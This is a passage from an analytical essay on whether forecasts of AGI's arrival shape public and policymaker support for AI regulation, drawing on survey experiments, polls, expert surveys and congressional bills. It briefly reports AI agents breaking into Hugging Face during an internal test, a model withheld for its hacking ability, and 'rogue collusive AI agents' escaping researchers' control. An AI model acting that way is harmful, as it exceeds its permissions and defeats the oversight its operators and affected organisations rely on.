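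Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and gave their views on several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation and public money for retraining.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which carries Menon and Zhang's abstract, reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss and did not increase support for any of those three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, the combined group was more concerned about unemployment than the control group but had the same policy preferences.

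UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is confusing about worry. According to one passage, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but according to a later one, worry rose significantly only in the 2060 group. The abstract settles the question because Menon and Zhang wrote it themselves, and it rules out a general effect of shorter timelines. The slight rise in anxiety must come from reading any forecast, whatever its date.

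The result for 2060 is also weak evidence that distant dates worry people more than near ones. Suppose that 40 per cent of the control group were worried, compared with 45 per cent of the 2026 and 2030 groups and 46 per cent of the 2060 group. With about 610 people in each group, a difference from the control group has to exceed roughly 5.5 points to be statistically significant. Only the 2060 group's difference is significant, although that group is just one point above the other two. The three groups together average 45.3 per cent, which is also significantly different from the control group, because a difference of 4.5 points is enough for the larger combined group. These invented figures reproduce every result that Menon and Zhang report, even though the date has practically no effect on worry in them.

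The null result on policy is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. With groups of 610, a single yes-or-no question would detect a true difference of eight percentage points about 80% of the time, but a difference of four points only about 30% of the time.

The theory should predict a small effect, because each step passes on only part of the change before it. If a nearer date made AGI feel half a standard deviation closer, and if 30 per cent of that change carried over to worry and 30 per cent of the change in worry to policy support, support would move by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations, or about two percentage points. Detecting that reliably would take about 7,700 people in each group. An effect of that size would hardly matter to a legislature, so whether the effect is small or absent, the common assumption that near dates create strong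 public demand for action is wrong.

### Why the date made so little difference

Some respondents probably did not believe the near dates. When they answered, the end of 2026 was less than three years away, and the press release suggests that 2060 may have seemed more credible. Reading about fast progress in AI only slightly changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear. The experiment therefore compared people who were given different dates, but their beliefs about timing may not have differed as much.

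People may also have learned nothing new from the near dates. In a survey from the previous summer, described below, the median American who expected AGI at all expected it within two years. A forecast of 2026 would have confirmed what that person already thought.

However, neither explanation accounts for the combined result. Reading a forecast made people more worried, so the text was strong and credible enough to have some effect, but the extra worry did not make them more supportive of a policy. Views on a basic income or retraining seem to rest on older convictions about welfare and the role of government that a paragraph about AI does not change. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang in which making people more aware of automation also did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Fixed policy views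 fit the evidence best, though they are probably not the full explanation.

The average may also hide opposite reactions. Because retraining takes years, a respondent who really believed AI would replace teachers and nurses by 2026 might reasonably see less point in paying for retraining and more point in a basic income. Dora, in the earlier example, turned down a slow research programme for the same reason.

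Menon and Zhang's results concern jobs, and people may react differently to the risk of a catastrophe. A basic income and retraining compensate people for harm, while a testing body or a power to halt development is meant to prevent it. Of the policies in the study, limits on automation come closest to prevention, and support for them did not change either. The respondents also read just one short text, once, when AI systems could do far less on their own than they can now.

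### Making the danger real instead of near

Evidence that something has already happened may persuade people more than a date does. In August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026). The first script relied on Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants dismissed the future dangers as conjecture or scaremongering. In the second round, the firm replaced the three men with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

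In the theory's terms, the new script reduced distance in probability without changing the date of AGI. The evidence is only suggestive, because focus groups are small, the two rounds involved different conversations, and participants were not randomly assigned to a script.

A much larger experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, had a similar result. Researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people. Stories of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants worried more about job loss, bias and disinformation. Those harms are both nearer and more certain than a catastrophe, so the comparison cannot show whether nearness or certainty explains the greater worry, though the focus groups suggest that certainty matters more.

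Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a more recent experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 1,500 people for June 2026. It measures support for AI regulation, among other things. Participants watch a video about technology replacing workers, technology helping workers, or an unrelated economics topic. The experiment does not vary the date when artificial general intelligence is expected, so it will not settle whether a nearer date makes people want more preparation. The registry lists no results so far.

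### What people already expect

Polls differ widely on when the public expects AGI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports results from Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, the institute asked 1,099 American adults how many years away they thought various kinds of AI were. Among those who did not answer "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

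The survey did not define any of these terms. By most definitions AGI is at least as capable as a person, so it cannot arrive three years before human-level AI. Respondents were evidently thinking of something weaker, perhaps a chatbot that can talk about anything.

People do not necessarily give later dates when the AI is described to them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 49 per cent of Americans expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. People also gave early dates before ChatGPT was released. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that machines would be able to beat the median person at almost all economically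 relevant tasks by 2028.

Most people surveyed in Sweden expected that AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 adults about this between June and October 2024, and 28.4 per cent said it would happen. Respondents who said yes to a development then chose the period in which they expected it.

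| Share of Swedish respondents who expected | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 21.2% | 4.1% | 17.4% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 59.1% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5% | 13.7% | 10.8% | 66.1% |

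Fors Connolly and colleagues summarise these answers as placing AGI more than 20 years away, but in their own figures only 5.4 per cent chose that period. Among the people who expected machines to do all jobs, nearly half expected it within ten years, and the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

Much of the difference from the American figures therefore comes from the "never" answers, which the Swedish percentages include and the AIMS median leaves out. The order of the questions probably matters too. The Swedish survey first asked people to choose between "will" and "will not", whereas AIMS asked them to guess a number of years and offered "never" as an alternative.

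Another part of AIMS shows how much this can change the answers. In spring 2023, respondents answered two questions about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. When they had to guess how many years away it was, 10 per cent said it would never come. When asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8 per cent said no and another 38 per cent were not sure.

Finally, "all types of jobs" is a demanding standard. Researchers also gave much later dates when AI Impacts asked them about every occupation instead of every task. More Swedes expected a superintelligence beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job, which is hard to explain except by the wording. On narrower questions, the public's answers can be similar to the experts', as they were when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked about METR's time horizon.

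The Swedish answers also show that people can expect serious harm from AI without expecting AGI. More than twice as many respondents expected a major rise in unemployment within ten years as expected machines able to do all jobs by then. Respondents who expected the unemployment but not the machines would have no reason to put off preparing for job losses if AGI were to arrive later.

### Support that was already high

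Of the Americans who answered the 2023 AIMS survey, about 63 per cent supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, 71 per cent supported government regulation that slows AI development, and 69 per cent supported a six-month pause.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. When the statement was "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", 37 per cent agreed. Since 71 and 37 add up to 108, at least 8 per cent of respondents agreed with both statements. The share who consistently wanted slower development must lie between 34 and 63 per cent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of how risk and trust relate to these views, addresses the problem by reversing the answers to the opposing statement and averaging them with the rest. Support for a pause was more stable,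 falling only to 66 per cent when the survey worded the question in the terms of the pause's critics.

Support remained high in 2026. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter AI rules, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the poll, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 63 per cent chose an outright ban on more powerful AI over no regulation at all. The second question offered no option in between, so the result does not show that 63 per cent want a ban.

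Researchers who aren't campaigning also find broad support, though their questions are usually milder. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI, widespread pessimism and substantial demand for government action. A poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that concern about AI crosses party lines, and that 41 per cent of workers were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

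This support probably does not depend on when people expect AGI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe found that 82 per cent of Americans wanted robots and AI to be carefully managed in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), 93.4 per cent of respondents who thought current rules were not strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, but so did 72.9 per cent of those who thought the rules were too strict. People who feared that AI would become uncontrollable also tended to distrust it in other ways, for instance as a source of false information.

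Pollsters rarely ask the same people both when they expect artificial general intelligence and what policies they support, which is the data needed to answer this question directly. The first four questions in the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover whether AI is a risk or an opportunity, how predictable its consequences are, whether it requires regulation and whether countries should cooperate, but none is about timing.

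AIMS, a survey of Americans, provides an indirect test because it included many of the same questions in late 2021 and spring 2023. Over that time, the dates people expected for sentient AI moved significantly closer, and the share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7 to 58.7 per cent. Support for banning sentient AI rose only from 57.7 to 61.5 per cent, a change that Anthis and colleagues could not firmly distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Menon and Zhang similarly found that worry increased while policy views did not change. The AIMS evidence is weaker, because the wording of the date question changed between the two surveys and ChatGPT was released in the meantime.

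Support is also so high that a nearer date could add little to it. If 86 per cent of voters already want an off switch, a forecast could win over at most the remaining 14 per cent. A nearer date might instead affect how much people would pay, or whether they would put AI ahead of health care when they vote. None of these polls included a price, so they could not have detected an effect on willingness to pay.

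### Researchers' dates and researchers' concern

People with similar forecasts can disagree about how urgently to prepare. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to estimate the chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The average estimate was 34 per cent among researchers and 36 per cent among the public. Yet the public leaned clearly towards governments passing regulation now, with an average score of 0.81 where zero is neutral, while the researchers averaged −0.10.

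McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that the public and AI experts make very different predictions about AI, but both groups worry that there will be too little regulation.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked experts both how far away they thought AGI was and how much it concerned them. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, most of them academic researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and Field reports that this belief correlates strongly with others in the survey. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

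| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers thought AGI was closer and more dangerous than the other groups did, as the common assumption would predict. But people in industry were less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away, and more inclined to call the risks overstated. The groups were small, with at most ten safety researchers and 18 people from industry, so the differences between academics and industry may be due to chance.

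The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about is hard to interpret because it combines a forecast with a judgement. Someone who expects AGI in 2075 and is already worried will disagree with it, and so will someone who expects AGI in 2030. Agreeing with it means not being worried, so answers will correlate to some extent with answers to other statements about worry, whatever people think about the date. At least 19 per cent of respondents must have agreed both with this statement and with the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have had in mind catastrophes that do not require AGI, or may have thought that researchers should worry even if other people need not.

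Even a clear correlation between expecting AGI soon and being concerned about it would not show that the expectation came first. A person might become concerned about AI, take a job in safety research, and adopt the shorter timelines of new colleagues. Someone who doubts that machines can have goals of their own may conclude both that AGI is distant and that it will be harmless. Familiarity with AI safety research could also influence both beliefs. Among Field's respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with the term.

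Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids these difficulties. Each respondent read one of four passages, including an extract from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AGI arriving within a few years, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the passages changed opinions significantly, but only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large effect. The written comments are more informative. Several readers objected to extrapolating from a graph, and one compared the argument to predicting that transistors will eventually shrink below the smallest possible length. Perhaps, like some of Menon and Zhang's respondents, these readers did not believe the near date they read about.

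The AI Impacts surveys cover a longer period. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving barely moved, while the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49 to 69 per cent. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier, but the share rose only one point, to 70 per cent. Different people answered each time, and many things besides forecasts changed over those years. But if nearer dates had caused the increase, most of it should have come between 2022 and 2023.

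## What policymakers expect and what they have done

Voters and researchers who want more preparation depend on officials to fund or require it. There was little evidence on when officials expect AGI until September 2026, when *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reported a survey of American national security practitioners. Four in five expected AGI by 2035. Yet by early December Congress had passed none of the main bills on the most advanced AI, and the legislators behind them mostly based their case on what AI could already do.

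### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former National Security Council directors. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Academics and technical experts from outside government made up much of the rest, so "policymakers" describes the group only loosely.

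The institute recruited participants through its professional networks rather than at random. It sent 350 invitations, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the people who answered, 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officials who rarely think about AI were unlikely to be invited and had little reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, so the results describe the part of the security establishment that already pays attention to AI. The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a pause in AI development, supported the project.

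The institute defined "AGI-like" systems as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems (artificial superintelligence) as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. "All domains" is more demanding than "most economically valuable work", but unlike the LEAP panel's definition, the institute's definitions don't require the system to be sold or run cheaply.

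Respondents gave an early, a middle and a late year for AGI. The median best guess was 2032. Some 63 per cent of respondents gave a best guess of 2032 or earlier, and 80 per cent gave one of 2035 or earlier. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said that AI would never reach it.

At almost the same time, the LEAP experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and the superforecasters gave 2047. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless describe their respondents' dates as close to those of professional forecasters. They compare them with a model from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the earliest, and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which sets a much lower bar. The practitioners' dates were 15 to 18 years earlier than the LEAP panel's, and the different definitions may not explain the whole gap.

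The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but a median of 33 per cent, though alarming, does not show confidence.

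Many respondents also seem to have been thinking of a loss of control that people could survive. While 87 per cent put the chance of such a loss at 10 per cent or more, only 26 per cent gave odds that high to an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

The institute then asked respondents for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in order to lead in AI. Thirty-five per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, 12 per cent set it at 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too unsure to name a figure. In its executive summary, the institute stresses that 61 per cent put the actual risk at or above their own limit, but this counts only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and about nine chose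 the same range twice. Someone who chose "1 to 5 per cent" both times may think the risk is 1 per cent and be willing to accept 4. Therefore, only about 25 of the 111 respondents clearly put the risk above their limit.

Respondents agreed more about how badly prepared the government is. When asked for the biggest gaps in defences against AI threats, 59 per cent chose speed of response and 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In their written answers, many complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and has no process for turning a warning sign into a decision. One wrote of the national security community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Only 5 per cent were very confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI.

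The respondents' median date for AGI was 2032, yet they leaned only slightly towards caution. Thirty-two per cent favoured safety over speed, 29 per cent favoured speed over safety, and 38 per cent wanted a balance. If expecting AGI soon led directly to wanting restraint, the lean should have been much stronger. Those who expected AGI earliest may still have been the most cautious, but the published analysis does not test whether dates and preferences were related.

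### What members of Congress have said

The evidence on Congress is less direct. In early 2026 an analyst used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. The analyst then used another model, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about a threat to humanity's existence, and how much they focused on competition with China. About 20 members, under 4 per cent of Congress, were scored as taking AGI seriously. The search found no substantial quotes on AI for 151 members, or 28 per cent.

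Scores like these can show that few members were talking publicly about AGI and that those who did came from both parties, but they don't measure what members believed. A senator who says nothing about AGI may never have thought about it, may think it is far off, or may expect it soon but think saying so won't win votes. The analyst checked the quotes against their sources and found few errors, but only spot-checked the scores and considered them noisy.

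The category is also very broad and has little to do with dates. Representative Brad Sherman expected a species more intelligent than humans "in our lifetime". Representative Ted Lieu compared AI to a steam engine that would become a supersonic jet engine "in a few years". Representative Eric Burlison said only that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies. All three counted as taking AGI seriously, though Sherman's remark is consistent with AGI arriving in the 2050s and Burlison's could be true without AGI.

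The 4 per cent figure for Congress and the 80 per cent figure for security practitioners are not directly comparable, so they do not show that legislators expect AGI much later than practitioners do. The practitioners, most of whom work on AI, answered a direct question in confidence, while the members of Congress were speaking in public about topics they chose.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the Capitol on 18 September 2025 to discuss AGI. Lieu and another member of Congress, Bill Foster, took part, and the Future of Life Institute was again a partner. Some expected AGI within the decade, others thought it was ten to 20 years away, and a few considered it too distant or too incoherent an idea to deserve lawmakers' sustained attention.

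Participants still broadly agreed that the government should plan early, because they saw uncertainty about when AGI would arrive as a reason to do so. They favoured measures that would be useful whenever it arrived, such as independent testing and contingency plans. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the published account does not show whether the two legislators shared this view.

The second meeting was a House subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that members worried about federal workers feeding sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran, and that many also brought up Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be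 "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to set guardrails and find in ten years that "the house is on fire". Frost's ten years is the closest the account comes to giving a date, and it refers to the consequences of inaction rather than the arrival of AGI.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older pair of surveys shows that officials' support for regulation can change quickly. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

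| Local officials who said the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Over the same year, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent. The main questions were about AI's effects over a fixed period, 2025 to 2050, so it is unclear from the answers whether officials had also come to expect powerful AI sooner.

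Democratic and Republican officials expected similar harms and benefits from AI but wanted different policies. In Menon and Zhang's experiment with the public, worry rose but policy views did not change. Both results suggest that people's beliefs about AI often influence the policies they want less than their politics do. Most of these officials also had little reason to form a firm view, since 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. Fifty-two per cent felt too poorly informed to make one.

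### What legislators have proposed

Federal policy began to change after the Mythos announcement. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift", most visible in the Trump administration, whose officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that lets developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

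Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced its rules for the largest developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares these proposals with three others from the second half of 2026.

| Proposal | Main effect | Timing in the proposal | Reason its sponsors gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) and FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, outside audits, incident reports | Funds a testing body in fiscal 2027–2029; the draft would block some state laws for three years | Threats are "here and growing by the day"; rules must keep pace with AI |
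| AI Kill Switch Act | Government can order a slowdown or shutdown | Rules due 90 days after enactment | A "common sense" power; followed a break-in by AI agents |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency reviews models before release | 30 days per review, with a possible 30 more | Government should check dangerous capabilities before release |
| Sanders's superintelligence ban | Permanent ban; advanced work stops until rules exist | Reintroduction planned for January 2027 | AI is advancing at "a pace once thought unimaginable" |

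None of these reasons is a predicted arrival date for AGI. Trahan's remark, quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, concerns threats that already exist. Obernolte spoke of rapid progress when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act with a Republican colleague, wants the government to look for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

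Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest to arguing from timelines. In a speech covered in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, he told Congress to act before AI outpaces humanity's ability to control it. But fast progress is a reason to hurry whether AGI is three years away or 15. Senator Adam Schiff does mention AGI, asking in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress is asleep "as we hurtle towards AGI and the unknown". As evidence, he cites researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and progress that has outrun earlier assumptions.

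The AI Kill Switch Act has the clearest link to an event. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Yet the bill might not have applied to that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The agents were in an internal test and used an unreleased OpenAI model. Lieu and Moran had probably written much of the bill before they knew these details. In that case, the break-in helps to explain the bill's timing but not its contents.

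In a speech on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He gave this nearness as a reason to act, but he was describing self-improving AI rather than artificial general intelligence, and "near" could mean a wide range of dates.

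### What has become law, and what it pays for

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package had cleared a House committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". The companies moved faster. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

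The states have gone further. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to disclose information, maintain safety plans and report incidents. California passed its law, SB 53, in 2025 (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026), before Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in, so legislators did not need those 2026 shocks to act. Their first measures were fairly mild, because requiring a company to disclose a risk does not stop it from taking that risk.

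California may soon do more. Its outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended emergency shutdown powers, continuous oversight by independent evaluators, and legal authority to cap the computing power that companies devote to having AI do AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December. In support of these proposals, Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that AI could begin to do essentially all the work of building its successors by the summer of 2027, so any limits must be in place within three to nine months. This timeline is Wiblin's, and Newsom may have had other reasons for his recommendations.

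Funding is the commitment policymakers are least likely to make insincerely, and so far they have provided little. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Congress had still not formally authorised it when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, which would authorise $100 million a year for three years. That money would have to cover evaluating AI systems, writing voluntary standards and, as Trahan's office explains, administering the licensing of outside auditors. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Even if it does, the annual sum would be a thousandth of the $100 billion a year that Jones called straightforward to justify for reducing AI risk.

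The sponsors did not tie the $100 million to a forecast, and its three-year period reflects how Congress budgets more than what anyone expects of AI. The funding would end with fiscal 2029, about three years before the security practitioners' median date for AGI, when independent testing would presumably matter most. Congress can renew the funding.

### Whether dates or events move officials

Enacted measures match stated timelines poorly, and governments are acting more slowly than they would if they shared the practitioners' forecast. The practitioners' median date for AGI is 2032, about six years from mid-2026. If regulation takes two to five years from drafting to enforcement, rules that Congress began drafting in June 2026 would take effect between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That is before the median date, but too late for many of the earlier dates that respondents considered plausible.

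The mismatch does not show that officials are insincere about when they expect AGI. Most people in the survey have no vote in Congress, and the members of Congress among them face a president who opposes binding rules. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, however soon their own members expect AGI.

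Events fit the timing of federal action better than forecasts do. Respondents to the security survey, which closed on 15 July, already expected AGI around 2032. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in six days later, and the kill switch bill came two days after that. Wiblin also credits the Hugging Face hacks and a resignation with doing the most to build support in Congress, and he guesses that overcoming a veto would take another shock at least as great. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day as the kill switch bill, was not a response to the break-in, because it came from a draft that was already seven weeks old.

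The larger difficulty is that the same news changes both when policymakers expect AGI and how much they fear it. Suppose a senator expects AGI in 2040. She reads about the break-in, decides that AI is further along than she thought, moves her date to 2032 and co-sponsors a bill the next week. A colleague keeps his date of 2040, but the break-in frightens him and he co-sponsors the same bill. The public record would not show which of them had changed their date. The surveys of local officials have the same problem. Support for regulation rose 18 points after ChatGPT's release, but AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier at about that time.

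The reasons legislators give may not be the ones that moved them. Focus groups found a real break-in far more persuasive than predictions by AI executives, and politicians know what persuades their audiences. A legislator who privately expects AGI by 2030 might well talk only about the Hugging Face break-in.

To separate the two influences, researchers would need to ask the same officials more than once when they expect AGI and which measures they support. If support rose after an incident among officials whose expected dates had not changed, the incident would be the more likely cause. The Institute for Security and Technology recorded the expected dates and policy views of 111 practitioners in the weeks before the most alarming AI incident to date, so it could run this test by surveying them again.

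## Why policymakers' urgency can differ from expert estimates

Officials depart from expert estimates in both directions, and both departures have critics. The American security practitioners surveyed in mid-2026 expected AGI 15 to 18 years earlier than the LEAP panel's experts and superforecasters did, while Congress acted as though it had plenty of time.

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Eryk Salvaggio (2025) complains that policymakers seem eager to please companies that say they can deliver AGI. He cites the AAAI survey, in which most researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. Salvaggio thinks politicians who face many connected problems with no quick solution will naturally want what the companies are selling. He warns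 that governments may then put off hard decisions, for instance by letting energy use grow in the hope that AGI will solve climate change.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, welcomed policymakers' growing openness to action in June 2026, but he worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that if AI keeps improving with computing power for only another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but Congress can take several years to pass a law.

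Both complaints can be right, because Salvaggio writes mainly about what governments promote and Amodei about what they fail to restrict. A government can say AGI is approaching to justify a new data centre and still pass no safety law. But neither measured what officials believe. Salvaggio's main example is a single conversation with a former White House adviser, and Amodei gives his own impression of how far policy lags.

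### What officials hear from the laboratories

Officials depend on AI companies for much of what they know about AI, and company leaders give some of the earliest dates for AGI. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that policymakers struggle to see how fast AI is improving because most of the research happens inside the leading laboratories. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him responding to METR, which had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR worked independently, but Anthropic had invited the review and redacted much of the detail before publication.

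Companies also help to write policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company had given draft legislation to a few congressional offices. Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to see its proposals written as a bill.

AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps companies attract investors. Warnings about its dangers look more sincere because they can invite costly regulation, but a slowdown that applied to every company might also preserve the leader's advantage.

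Laboratories seem to influence officials most when their claims support something the officials already want. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported Amodei's proposal to slow down, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". To measure this influence properly, researchers could compare the AGI arrival dates given by officials who often meet laboratory staff with those given by similar officials who don't.

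### Agreement about the present and disagreement about the trend

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October, suggests that knowing more about what AI can already do is not the main reason people inside a laboratory give earlier dates. The survey asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions in August. Charles Jones, whose model of safety spending appeared earlier, co-wrote the study.

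Ninety-one per cent of the responding staff and 39 per cent of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. But nine in ten staff expected it to be able to by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the adults.

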